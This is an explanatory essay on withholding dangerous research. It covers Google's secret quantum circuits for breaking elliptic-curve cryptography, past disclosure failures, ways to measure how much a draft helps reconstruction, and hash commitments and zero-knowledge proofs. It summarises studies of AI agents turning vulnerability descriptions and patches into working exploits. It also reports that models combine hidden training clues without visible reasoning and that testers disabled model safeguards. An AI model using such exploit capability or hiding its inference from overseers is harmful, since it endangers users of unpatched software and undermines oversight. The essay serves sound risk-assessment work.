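Readers can easily confuse the number of gates needed for one addition with the number needed for the whole attack. Ivezic's *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026), a report by a quantum security consultant, opens with a gate count for breaking the cryptography that is roughly the count for one addition, about a thirtieth of the correct figure. Later, the report gives the correct totals for the faster circuits.

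Schrottenloher says he got the overall structure from Google's paper, including which version of Shor's algorithm the team had used and how many additions it needed. He took the main idea for the resource-intensive part from an earlier paper by members of the same team, and added improvements to the arithmetic that he believes nobody had described before. He did not dispute Google's reasons for secrecy, and said only that he was following the earlier practice of making such results fully reproducible.

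Few readers could have done the same. Schrottenloher had already co-written the design that used the fewest qubits, so he was among the people best prepared to reconstruct the withheld circuits. His success shows that a leading specialist could do this in two months, but it is weak evidence of what a criminal group without such a specialist could do. It also doesn't show how much Google's announcement helped him, because he might have reached the same design from the earlier paper alone.

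### Earlier papers and harmless releases

That earlier paper was Khattar, Shutty and colleagues (2025), *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits*. It was mainly about a quantum algorithm for an optimisation problem unrelated to breaking codes. But much of the computation in both that algorithm and the attack on elliptic curves is similar arithmetic, and the paper described a way to do this arithmetic with less memory. Its abstract mentions that the improvements apply to Shor's algorithm.

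Gidney says the team knew that anyone could work out the secret from its earlier papers. It did not expect the secret to last the year. He compares secrets to lies, because keeping one means keeping others. Quantum circuits share the same basic parts, so improving one tends to improve the rest, and a team that wants to hide a better attack may also have to hide better multiplication.

According to Gidney's dates, he had found the more efficient attack by about the middle of 2025, some months before the optimisation paper appeared. To keep the attack secret, the team would have had to remove a central technique from that paper, which was on a different subject, at a time when they apparently still expected to publish both. Researchers rarely think about secrecy that early. By March 2026 the technique was public and the team could no longer withdraw it.

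Each paper alone would have been much less useful to an attacker. Khattar and colleagues described the technique but gave no working circuits for the curve that Bitcoin uses. Babbush and colleagues showed how much less computing an attack on that curve could require, but withheld the means of achieving this. From the two papers together, a specialist could learn what to build and how to start. US classification rules address this problem by allowing officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts if it reveals something that the separate facts do not. Independent researchers often don't even have a list of what their own colleagues have published.

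The team has since confirmed the connection in a later revision of Khattar and colleagues' paper, which states that the withheld circuits adapted its technique from polynomials to whole numbers. Schrottenloher had already published a reconstruction by then, so the confirmation did little harm. Before a reconstruction appears, readers could use the same statement to work out which of many possible papers to study.

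### What the figures give away

Other researchers can use published performance figures as a target and to test their own designs. Someone with a rough design for point addition could count its qubits and gates and see whether it did as well as Google's. Babbush and colleagues also stated that the memory grows by about 4.5 qubits for each bit of the key. Schrottenloher's design needs about 4.4. A researcher whose design needed nine qubits per bit would have known it was the wrong approach and could have dropped it.

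Some of this precision was probably unnecessary. A single rounded limit of, say, 1,500 qubits and 100 million gates would have supported the same advice to replace the cryptography soon. It would also have given rivals a less precise target and hidden that the team had two variants, one saving memory and the other time. But Google's claim would have been weaker, and sceptics of quantum computing might have been harder to convince. Rounding might not have delayed Schrottenloher much anyway, since he could get the main idea elsewhere.

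Sometimes the figure is the most dangerous part of the research. Aaronson writes in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* that Google's choice reminded him of the physicists Frisch and Peierls. In 1940 they calculated how much uranium-235 a chain reaction would need and did not publish the answer. Publishing the amount while hiding the calculation would have protected very little, because anyone who learned how small the amount was would have known that a bomb was worth attempting.

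Published figures are less useful to someone who can't easily test a guess. A computer can simulate a circuit for point addition on thousands of inputs. A biologist who reads exactly how much a change altered a microbe's behaviour also knows what result to aim for, but would usually need a laboratory, materials and weeks of work to test a guess.

### Gidney's three objections

Gidney no longer favours the approach he helped to design and concludes, "We should just publish openly." The earlier paper revealed this particular secret, but he would have expected the secrecy to fail soon anyway. He also gives three reasons why zero-knowledge proofs are a poor way to share such research.

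Knowing that a solution exists can be enough to help a reader find it. Gidney recalls the mathematician George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he had mistaken them for homework. A researcher who knows that an answer exists can stop worrying that the search is hopeless. Bostrom's example of the fission bomb shows the same effect outside quantum computing, and it applies to any partial disclosure.

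Announcing a result helps others most when doubt was their main obstacle. The Californian researchers who announced a new botulinum toxin revealed very little by saying that it existed, because nobody could deduce its genetic sequence from that. Google's announcement revealed more, because a specialist who believed it knew that a calculation whose outline was already public could be made much more efficient.

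Gidney also objects that refusing to share a solution draws attention to it, as the attempted ban on *Spycatcher* drew attention to the book. He calls this the Streisand effect. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and he thinks wide publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on one of its problems by a hundred.

*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) supports him. It describes a public competition to design a circuit for point addition with the lowest score, calculated by multiplying the circuit's number of qubits by its average number of gates. Gidney says the competition was a direct consequence of Google's paper. More than a hundred people took part, many with the help of AI agents, and a program checked every entry. By 26 July 2026 the organisers had received 826 entries, and the best had cut the starting score by 86 per cent, to less than half of Google's.

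The contest task was slightly easier than the step in a real attack, because the circuit received one of its two points as ordinary data. Long and colleagues therefore built a version that fits the full attack. It used 1,162 qubits and about 1.68 million gates, both still below Google's figures, though the team cautions that the designs follow different accounting rules.

The contest is better evidence that attention speeds up improvement than that it speeds up reconstruction. Entrants could read Schrottenloher's paper, and some of their largest gains came after they adopted an approach that Khattar and colleagues had introduced and Schrottenloher had adapted. Most of the changes that the organisers accepted were small trims to an existing design. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both the contest paper and the earlier Google paper that withheld the circuits. Realmscape's *How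 zero-knowledge proofs make quantum circuits "private"* quotes him as predicting that the best algorithms would go unpublished from then on, but within months he was helping the contest's entrants publish better ones.

The strength of the attention effect depends on what newcomers can do. The contest needed no laboratory, its entrants began with a working circuit, and they could use a program to check whether each change had helped. Much of computer security is similar, although so many people already look for flaws in popular software that an announcement mostly redirects them. In biology, publicity may draw as many readers, but most of them can't test their ideas. It could still attract the few who have both a laboratory and bad intentions, and researchers would learn nothing about them from a public contest.

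Gidney's remaining objection is that a zero-knowledge proof hides the solution but identifies the people who have it, so somebody could threaten them until they talk. He thinks it would be foolish to publish such a proof if code-breaking quantum computers already existed and only the author knew how to drastically reduce the resources an attack needs. This worry has little to do with zero-knowledge proofs as such, since it also applies to a named biologist who keeps a dangerous sequence secret, or to anyone whose files a government could steal. A zero-knowledge proof could even be published anonymously because it convinces people regardless of who wrote it, whereas an ordinary scientific claim usually depends on its author's reputation.

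His recommendation is well supported for quantum circuits, where secrecy gained about two months, during which nobody had a machine that could run the attack. But one case is not enough to extend it to every field. Google's circuits were unusually easy to reconstruct because specialists already had the central technique and could test their guesses on a computer.

### When the fix points to the flaw

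Project Zero's warning that attackers learn about flaws by studying the fixes has some well-known precedents.

In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the Domain Name System, or DNS, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. An attacker could use the flaw to send people to a false site. The makers of the main DNS software released fixes together on 8 July, and Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public until he gave a talk on 6 August.

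On 21 July Thomas Dullien, a researcher then known as Halvar Flake, published a guess that was largely correct. The security firm Matasano, whose staff already knew the details, then posted a full explanation by mistake, ending the secrecy after 13 of the planned 29 days. Matasano soon took the post down, but other people had copied it, and working attack code appeared within days.

The fix revealed fairly little, since it strengthened a general defence that experts had long recommended. But experts could see from it which part of the system to think about, and they knew from Kaminsky's announcement that the effort would be worthwhile. Matasano's mistake then confirmed Dullien's guess. Anyone withholding details has to make sure that everyone who knows the answer can ignore other people's guesses, which should be expected.

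The fix played a larger part with Meltdown, a flaw in many processors, mainly Intel's, that let ordinary programs read memory reserved for the operating system. Researchers reported the flaw to Intel in 2017, and the companies involved planned to announce it on 9 January 2018. The developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, work in public and had to change it before then.

Anyone following the Linux developers' work could see them hurrying to add a large change that would slow many computers down, and observers asked what could justify it. In late December an engineer at AMD, a rival of Intel, proposed exempting AMD's processors. His brief explanation of why they did not need the protection hinted at what was wrong with the others. By 2 January the press was reporting a serious flaw in Intel's processors, and the researchers published their findings on 3 January, six days earlier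 than planned.

Both failures were partial. The secrecy around DNS ended 16 days early and the secrecy around Meltdown six days early, but by then developers had prepared many of the fixes. Users who had not yet installed them lost some protection. The withheld details only had to stay secret for weeks or months, whereas there was no foreseeable date when Google's circuits would no longer need to be secret.

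Protective measures outside computing can also point to a danger. If a company that screens DNA orders published an addition to its list of worrying sequences, readers would learn what somebody had started to worry about. The company can keep the list private, but a customer may still learn something when the company refuses an order. Linux developers could not keep their changes private, because users need the software itself.

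### A method that stayed hidden for long enough

Researchers successfully withheld a method in the case of a forged web certificate. A certificate is a digital document that lets a browser confirm a website is genuine. In 2008, some companies that issue certificates still signed them using MD5, a function that reduces any document to a short fingerprint. Cryptographers had already shown how to make two different documents with the same MD5 fingerprint.

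On 30 December 2008 Alexander Sotirov, Marc Stevens and five colleagues announced that they had used a weakness in the MD5 hash function to forge a certificate that browsers would trust. They could have used it to vouch for a false copy of almost any secure website. They demonstrated the result and explained the general approach, but withheld the improved technique that had made the forgery practical. They also gave the certificate an expiry date that had already passed, so it would be of little use if stolen. The company whose signature they had exploited stopped using MD5 for new certificates almost at once, and the team published its full method in 2009.

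No public reconstruction is known from the months in between, even though several of the weaknesses in Google's case were present. The announcement was famous, the authors were easy to identify, and some of them had published an earlier version of the technique in 2007. The main difference was probably that the remedy came quickly, and the secret had to last only a few months. Once certificate companies stopped signing with MD5, a reconstruction would have been much less useful to an attacker. It would also have required rare mathematical skill and a great deal of computing power, for which the team had used about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles.

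This success has a limit, because outsiders learn only about reconstructions that somebody reveals. In 2012, analysts found that the makers of a spying program called Flame had forged a certificate through the same general weakness in MD5. The makers had used a variant that cryptographers had not seen before, and had apparently developed it in secret. A capable government may likewise have worked out Google's circuits before Schrottenloher did, and would have had no reason to publish them.

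### Publishing everything or nothing

In a later essay, *The Coming CRQC Blackout*, Ivezic (2026) agrees with Gidney that open publication serves defenders best but expects institutions to conclude the opposite. (A CRQC is a quantum computer large enough to break real cryptography.) He predicts that lawyers and security officials will notice that Google failed to keep its secret because readers had an announcement, exact figures and a trail of earlier papers, and that a laboratory that publishes nothing gives readers none of these. Ivezic mentions rumours that some companies are already holding back results but says he can't verify them. He runs a firm that advises clients on quantum risks, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

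Oratomic, another company, chose full openness rather than Google's middle course. It published its own estimates for a quantum attack on 31 March, the day of Google's announcement. It argued that secrecy would slow the whole field, and that credible public estimates give researchers, businesses and governments a better basis for planning than speculation.

Ivezic supports his prediction with two older secrets. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised the method later known as RSA, and the agency kept it classified until 1997. In 1974 IBM researchers discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers. They strengthened the cipher they were designing to resist the attack, then kept the technique secret at the request of the US National Security Agency.

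GCHQ and IBM both stayed silent for far longer than Google's circuits stayed secret, and IBM's users benefited from the stronger cipher throughout. But academics reinvented GCHQ's method while it was still classified, and outside researchers rediscovered IBM's technique in the late 1980s, in both cases without a released part to work from.

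## Testing a draft for reconstruction, with experts and with AI models

Google's team had already published its announcement when it learned how quickly a specialist could reconstruct its circuits. An author can try to find this out before publishing by asking other people, or AI models, to recover the withheld part from the draft. American officials faced a similar question in 1945 when deciding how much to tell the public about the atomic bomb.

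### The rules behind the Smyth Report

According to FAS's *Security Classification of Information*, American scientists had voluntarily limited what they published about nuclear fission even before the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. The project then extended secrecy to universities and private companies. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the government published an official account by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, known as the *Smyth Report*. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wrote in the foreword that military security prevented the full story from being told. Engineers and scientists were the readers best able to work out what had been left out, and they were also the readers Smyth was writing for. He explained in the preface that they could help their fellow citizens understand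 the bomb.

Two of the rules about what Smyth could include concerned reconstruction. One allowed a fact if competent scientists could deduce or guess it from what was already known and the fact that the project had succeeded. The other allowed a fact if 15 competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory in a year or less.

The rule about deduction had a sensible starting point, because every reader in August 1945 knew that the bomb worked. An account published by the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, calls this "the great disclosure". After it, any large industrial country with capable scientists could eventually build a bomb, and secrecy could only delay it. The officials therefore had to weigh the value of public understanding against the time that publication might save another country.

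The rule about 15 scientists quantified that time, but only for each fact separately. If the report contained 20 facts that each just met the limit, it could save a rival up to 300 scientist-years of work. The rule also relied on someone's estimate of what such a group could do, and did not require anyone to test that estimate with a real group.

### Measuring reconstruction uplift

An author can replace the estimate with an experiment. Before it starts, the author writes down what counts as recovering the withheld part and chooses a judge who already knows the answer. One group of testers receives the draft and can use any public material. A matched group, with similar skills, gets the same time and tools but only the public material. Reconstruction uplift is the difference between their success rates:

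uplift = share who succeed with the draft − share who succeed without it

Suppose an author recruits 40 specialists, puts 20 in each group and gives them 30 days. The table shows an invented set of results.

| Time allowed | Succeed with the draft | Succeed without it | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4 of 20 (20%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 20 points |
| 7 days | 9 of 20 (45%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | 30 points |
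| 30 days | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 points |

In this example, the draft has tripled the success rate after a week, but half of the specialists have found the answer without it after a month, so the draft mainly saves time. That would matter a great deal if a fix were due in ten days, and much less if the information had to stay secret for years.

A small uplift means that the draft gives little away, but the secret may already be easy to work out. The secret is fairly safe if 5 per cent succeed in both groups, but there is hardly a secret left to protect if 90 per cent do. An author should therefore report both success rates as well as the difference.

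Small groups also give imprecise estimates. With 20 people in each group, the 30-point uplift after a week has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 57 points. With 80 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to about 17 to 43 points. Even if none of 20 testers recovered the secret, the true success rate for people like them could be as high as 14 per cent.

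It is hard to keep the comparison group uninformed, because asking them to look for a particular secret tells them that it exists, which may be the most useful information in the draft. The test then underestimates uplift, because both groups have the hint. The author could add a third group and ask it only to look for important weaknesses in the same area. Another group could receive a less detailed draft, such as one with rounded figures, to show whether the exact figures were helping.

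### Software flaws as a ready-made test

Computer security researchers have run similar experiments on AI models, though they wanted to measure how well the models could hack. After someone reports a software flaw, a public database usually carries a short description of it, often without the steps needed to exploit it. The description resembles the released part, and a working exploit, which uses the flaw to break into or disrupt a system, resembles the withheld part.

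*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 flaws this way, using AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a terminal and a web browser. The agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87 per cent) when it had the description and up to five attempts. Without the description it exploited one (7 per cent), so the uplift was 80 percentage points.

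The same descriptions did not measurably help nine other models, which failed on every flaw. An author who tested a draft only on those models would have concluded it was safe to publish.

The number of attempts also made a large difference. With the description, GPT-4 succeeded in 40 per cent of single attempts, less than half its success rate when allowed five attempts. An attempt cost 3.52 dollars on average, or 8.80 dollars per success. Fang and colleagues estimated that a human expert would cost 25 dollars.

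Most of the flaws (11) were too recent for GPT-4 to have learned about them in training, and it exploited nine of these. But it could search the web, so it may have used a flaw's description to find more details there. Without the description, it still identified the correct flaw in a third of cases but usually could not exploit it. At OpenAI's request, Fang and colleagues left the agent's instructions out of the paper and offered them to people who asked.

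*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on 40 critical flaws in web applications, using three agents and a later model, GPT-4o. The highest success rate, again over five attempts, was 25 per cent with the description and 13 per cent without it. The two rates may come from different agents, so the 12-point difference is only a rough guide to uplift. (The paper's introduction gives 13 per cent as the rate with the description, but its results and conclusion give 25.)

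One of the three agents, AutoGPT, did better without the description. When it had no particular flaw to aim for, it sometimes found an easier one in the same application. This is a successful attack but not a reconstruction of the withheld flaw, so someone testing a draft ought to notice that an attacker may not need the withheld part.

The agents without a description also had some help in this comparison. Their instructions directed them to a vulnerable application and listed eight kinds of attack that would count as success, whereas a real attacker would first have to choose a target.

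### Exploits from published patches

A patch usually reveals more than a description, since anyone can compare the software before and after it. Several experiments in 2026 measured how often AI models could use that difference to create an exploit.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., April 2026) reports a test that Anthropic ran on the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. Claude Mythos Preview received a list of 100 known flaws, picked out 40 that looked exploitable, and tried to write an exploit for each. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott et al., June 2026) reports a test that used patches for the Firefox browser and for Windows. Firefox's source code is public, but for Windows the model had to work from the compiled programs, a rough automatic reconstruction of their code, and Microsoft's short public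 advisories. *Aftershock* (2026) describes a test in which an AI system tried to turn known Linux kernel flaws into attacks on Android, which uses the same kernel.

| Experiment | Flaws attempted | Working exploits | Cost per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, Linux | 40, chosen from 100 | More than half | Under $1,000 and under $2,000 in two examples |
| Xiao and colleagues, Firefox | 18 | 8 | Not reported |
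| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | 21 | 8 | About $2,000 |
| *Aftershock*, Android | 38 | 17 | $1,692 |

These success rates don't measure uplift, because none of the experiments had a matched group working without the patch. If the model could occasionally find the same flaw unaided, the uplift is somewhat smaller than the success rate. That is a real possibility with Mythos Preview, which has found many flaws without a patch.

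The rates also depend on which flaws the researchers count. Mythos Preview selected its own 40 Linux flaws and presumably left out the hardest. The 38 Android attempts came after an earlier stage in which 114 attempts to reproduce a flaw had failed. The cost also depends on what the researchers count. The median successful Android exploit cost 321 dollars, but including failures and the search for suitable flaws, each success cost more than five times as much. The higher figure better estimates an attacker's costs, because attackers also pay for failed attempts.

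Speed may matter more than cost here. Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had published the fix for the first of those flaws 18 days before it released the repaired version to users. An attacker with the same model could have had a working exploit for almost all of those 18 days.

Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely, or less likely, to lead to an exploit. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14, crashing the system, and turned at least one into a full exploit. A crash falls far short of an exploit, so this does not show that most of the ratings were wrong. But Xiao and colleagues argue that Microsoft calibrated the ratings to human researchers and may have to change them. A specialist who decides that nobody could work out the missing part of a draft may also be assuming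 that only humans will try.

Three other agents did worse in *CyberBinGym* (2026), also working from compiled patches without source code. Codex produced an exploit in 20 per cent of tasks, Claude in 6 per cent and Kimi in none. But all three found the flaw in most tasks, with success rates 64 to 79 percentage points higher than for exploits. An author who counted only working exploits would have given Kimi a score of zero, although it had usually found the flaw.

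*FORGE* (2026) handles this by grading how far each attempt got. Its agents tried 603 published flaws at an average cost of $1.50 each. They triggered 409 but gained full control in only 33 cases. The system generated small test applications as targets, so real software might be harder to attack. Grading partial progress is useful for testing a draft because a reader does not have to finish the work alone. *ExploitGym* (2026), another test of AI agents, warns that skilled attackers could adapt an agent's unfinished attempt into a working exploit.

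### Hints scattered across many documents

In all these tests, someone gave the AI model the description or the patch, along with instructions. A model might also reconstruct a secret from separate documents in its training data, even if nobody had put them together. A developer who deletes every training document that states a dangerous method might therefore still produce a model that can reconstruct it.

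Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested the idea with a harmless secret. They assigned code numbers to five large cities, including Paris and Tokyo, and trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 further on about 25,000 statements, each giving a coded city's distance or direction from a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. No single statement named a coded city or was enough to identify one. When asked which city a number stood for, the model gave the right name 56 per cent of the time on average. It could also often pick a typical food of the city's country from several choices.

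The model did this without writing out any reasoning, so an overseer reading its answers would not have seen it combine the evidence. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but the results were unreliable on harder tasks. The training material also contained only clues, whereas real clues are scattered through a vast amount of irrelevant text. Treutlein and colleagues thought that 2024 models were unlikely to manage the more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

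Later results are mixed. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), researchers trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots and then on examples of how one of them behaved. GPT-4o could infer which chatbot had produced the examples for at least some behaviours, but the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises related findings, including that a model trained on examples of insecure code could state that its code was insecure without having been told.

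*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) examines how much training text has to be deleted to hide a fact from a model. The researchers removed Persian passages that contained both the subject of a question and its answer, but left the English text alone. The model could still retrieve too many of the answers for the facts to count as unseen in Persian. Deleting passages based on the subject alone removed 8.5 per cent of the Persian text and lowered the model's accuracy further, while removing a similar amount at random made almost no difference. These were ordinary facts, but the result suggests that cutting the sentence that states a secret may leave enough related text for a model to recover it.

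Models can generally combine facts more easily when a user supplies them in the prompt. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) reports that models did this easily but had trouble combining facts they had learned separately in training. Treutlein and colleagues found the opposite in their test with cities, but they gave an old model up to 200 bare measurements and did not let it reason in writing.

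For an author, the more realistic danger is therefore a reader who collects the relevant papers and gives them all to a model. A test should copy that reader by giving the strongest available model the draft and the team's earlier publications, and letting it reason for as long as a determined user would. In Google's case, that would have meant including the earlier paper on optimisation.

### Why biology is harder to test

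Software suits these experiments unusually well. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) points out that writing an exploit is difficult but checking one usually takes little effort and gives a clear result, so an agent can try something, see it fail and adjust. Laboratory biology rarely gives such quick feedback.

A test of a biology draft would normally end with a written answer, which a judge compares with the withheld part. This can overestimate the danger. Suppose a tester submits ten possible answers and one is correct. A judge who knows the secret can recognise the correct answer immediately, but an attacker would have no quick way to identify it, unlike in software, where they could run all ten. The author should therefore limit the number of guesses, or ask testers to rank them and count only the top one or two.

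A written test can also underestimate the danger, because testers who only read and write cannot learn from failed experiments as a patient group with a laboratory could. Letting testers run the experiments would remove that difference, but it might produce the dangerous material the author was trying to keep out of other people's hands.

For these reasons, an author shouldn't treat the success rates in the table as evidence that reconstruction would be either easy or hard in biology. The rates show how well models reconstruct a secret when the models can check their own guesses.

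### How long a failed attempt stays reassuring

A model's failure to recover the withheld part is evidence only about that model at the time of the test. Anthropic's own tests show how soon the result can change. In March 2026 the company wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Given flaws from an earlier version of Firefox, it had produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview produced 181 when they repeated the experiment.

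Someone who had relied on the earlier result to publish in March could not have withdrawn the paper in April. The risk is greatest for secrets that must be kept for years, such as Google's circuits. *ExploitGym* states that the limited reliability of today's agents should not be taken as a lasting guarantee of safety. The agents it tested had one attempt per task, a limited time and budget, and no specialised tools, so even today's attackers might do better.

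Safeguards can also make a draft look safer than it is. Commercial models often refuse requests about hacking or dangerous biology. If a tester counts a refusal as a failure to reconstruct the withheld details, the result measures the safeguard rather than the draft, and an attacker may be able to bypass the safeguard or use a model without one. Xiao and colleagues could switch off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models because they worked there. Most authors would need a developer's help to do the same.

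Tests with experts are difficult because the best ones may have no equals to compare them with. The best test of Google's draft would have been to give it to Schrottenloher, but there was no comparable expert to work without it. In a small field, an author can ask two or three leading specialists what they would try first and how long they think it would take. Their answers could reveal an obvious leak, such as an earlier paper that the author had forgotten, but would not give a reliable estimate of uplift. A larger test with less capable people would also be of limited use, because their success would be weak evidence of what the best specialist could do with the draft.

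### The test as a source of leaks

Testing a draft requires showing it to people who would not otherwise have seen it. If they recover the withheld part, they know it too, and their notes contain a version that someone could steal. Testers in the comparison group who work it out without the draft also know it. Any of these testers could accidentally reveal it, as Matasano did with the DNS flaw.

Testing a draft with an AI model could expose its contents. The company that runs the model may keep a record of the conversation and might use it in training. An agent with internet access could also send parts of the draft elsewhere when it searches for related work. Xiao and colleagues ran their agents without internet access, and an author could do the same. An author could also keep the draft from the company by running a model on a private computer, but that model may be weaker than the best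 commercial one, which would make the test less informative.

An author can limit the exposure by practising on an old finding whose full details are already public. The author removes the same kinds of detail from it as from the new draft, then measures how often testers can restore them. This shows whether that way of cutting a paper generally works, without revealing the new finding to anyone. But the testers may remember the answer instead of working it out. Carlini and colleagues could not completely rule this out for their Linux flaws, some of which had been public for more than a year. Xiao and colleagues avoided the problem in their Windows test by choosing flaws that became public after the training cutoff of every model they used.

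## Proving a claim without showing the method

When an author withholds a method, readers lose what they would normally use to check the claim. To make up for this, authors have tried publishing a fingerprint of the hidden text and revealing the text later, giving a mathematical proof about it, or letting a trusted outsider read it and report back.

### Hash commitments

A hash function turns text of any length into a fixed-length string called a hash. Anyone can run the function, and the same text always gives the same hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into 64 characters that begin d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop to the sentence gives a completely different hash, which begins ef537f25.

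To make a hash commitment, an author writes up the finding, computes its hash and publishes only the hash. When the author later publishes the text, anyone can hash it and check that the hashes match. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the text, so the hash reveals almost nothing about the finding. The author also can't substitute a different text, because it isn't feasible to find two texts with the same hash.

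The protection against substitution depends on the hash function. MD5, whose weakness made it possible to forge a web certificate in 2008, no longer provides it. An author who used MD5 could prepare two reports with the same hash, describe a flaw in one and declare the software sound in the other, then reveal whichever turned out to be correct.

Readers can often guess a short secret from its hash. Suppose a biologist publishes a hash of one microbe's name, taken from a public list of 60. A reader can hash all 60 names to find the match. The usual defence is to add a long random string to the text before hashing it, and to reveal the string only when the text is revealed.

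An author can also cheat by making many commitments. Someone who publishes the hashes of ten conflicting forecasts can later reveal the one that came true and keep quiet about the other nine. Readers will notice only if they can see all ten hashes and which forecasts the author never revealed.

### Anthropic's ledger of software flaws

When Carlini and colleagues described Claude Mythos Preview's abilities in April 2026, over 99 per cent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. The team therefore discussed several flaws without naming the software, and admitted that this made some of its claims hard to verify. It published the hashes of 15 flaw reports and exploits, and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. The team acknowledged in a footnote that the files "could be empty", since the hashes prove nothing about their contents.

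Anthropic has since expanded this into a public ledger of hashes, one for each finding that it has reported or plans to report. The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026). Each entry shows more as the finding moves towards publication. (Maintainers are the people who look after a piece of open-source software.)

| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has not yet told the maintainer | The hash and a commitment date |
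| Anthropic has sent its report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery |
| The disclosure window has closed | Also the identifier, the project and the type of flaw |
| Anthropic has withdrawn the entry | The hash and commitment date stay, with a mark showing the withdrawal |

Keeping the withdrawn entries is a good safeguard against selective revealing. If Anthropic committed to many doubtful findings and withdrew the ones that failed, readers could count the withdrawn ones.

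The commitment dates are less reliable because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash or first listed it. To confirm that a text existed by a certain day, a reader has to rely on when the hash became public, which someone else's saved copy of the ledger could establish.

The ledger comes with figures for each step between finding a flaw and fixing it.

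| Step | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that contractors were validating every report before it went out, but warned that Anthropic might have to relax this. By November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reported flaws (63 per cent) straight to maintainers without this outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Anthropic warns that the unchecked reports may include false alarms.

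### What critics asked for, and what later disclosures confirmed

Ten days after the April announcement, the security specialist Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, that Anthropic had shown the public "a highlight reel of spectacular successes". They wanted to know how often the model reported flaws that did not exist. Anthropic had said that its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of 198 reports, but that figure does not show how many false alarms somebody had to filter out. Researchers had found that similar models which catch nearly every real flaw may also report plausible but nonexistent ones in correct code.

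Schneier and Lie thought Anthropic was probably trying to act responsibly, but they objected that a private company was deciding alone which infrastructure to defend first, and that outsiders had too little information to judge its decision. They called for independent audits and the compulsory publication of overall performance figures. One reader of the essay went further, arguing that without a large number of patches for critical flaws, there was no evidence for the claims.

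Later disclosures gave that reader a fairly good answer. By November, Anthropic's findings had received 230 entries in CVE, the standard public catalogue of software flaws. About 95 of these were public, and they clearly showed that the model had found real flaws in widely used software such as OpenSSL, nginx, FreeBSD and the Linux kernel. Anthropic's list rates ten of the public entries critical and 43, nearly half, medium or low.

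Schneier and Lie got only part of what they wanted. The outside firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed, which is the kind of overall figure the two had asked for. But Anthropic hired the firms, and the reviewed findings are not a random sample of the 37,966 because Anthropic gives priority to the flaws that look most serious. The confirmed total also includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable but slow measure. Maintainers had patched only about 12 per cent of the reported flaws.

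This confirmation came from the maintainers, the security firms and the public catalogue, not from the hashes. Readers can use a hash to check that Anthropic did not improve its description of a flaw after seeing the maintainer's fix, which helps settle who knew what and when. A hash is almost useless to an author who never intends to publish the text, because readers will have nothing to compare with the hash.

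### How Google's zero-knowledge proof worked

A zero-knowledge proof can support a claim even if the details are never revealed. Trail of Bits gives the example of a program that adds two numbers. Someone secretly enters 2 and 3, then publishes the answer, 5, with a proof that the program produced it from numbers they know. A reader can verify the proof but can't tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

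Google's team replaced the addition with a program that examines a quantum circuit. The secret input was its circuit for point addition, the step that the attack repeats. The team ran the program inside SP1, software that can run an ordinary program and produce a proof that it ran correctly. As Babbush and colleagues explain, the program had four tasks:

1. Compute the hash of the secret circuit and make it public.
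2. Generate 9,024 test inputs from the circuit's own bytes.
3. Simulate the circuit on every input and check that it added the points correctly.
4. Count the qubits and gates, and check that the totals stayed within stated limits.

For each of the team's two circuits, readers received the hash, the limits, and a short proof that the program had finished without finding an error.

Ordinary computers can't simulate most large quantum circuits. But point addition is ordinary arithmetic, and the team built its circuits only from operations that an ordinary computer can simulate. The proof therefore covers a single addition, and readers have to use a public formula to calculate the resources the whole attack would need.

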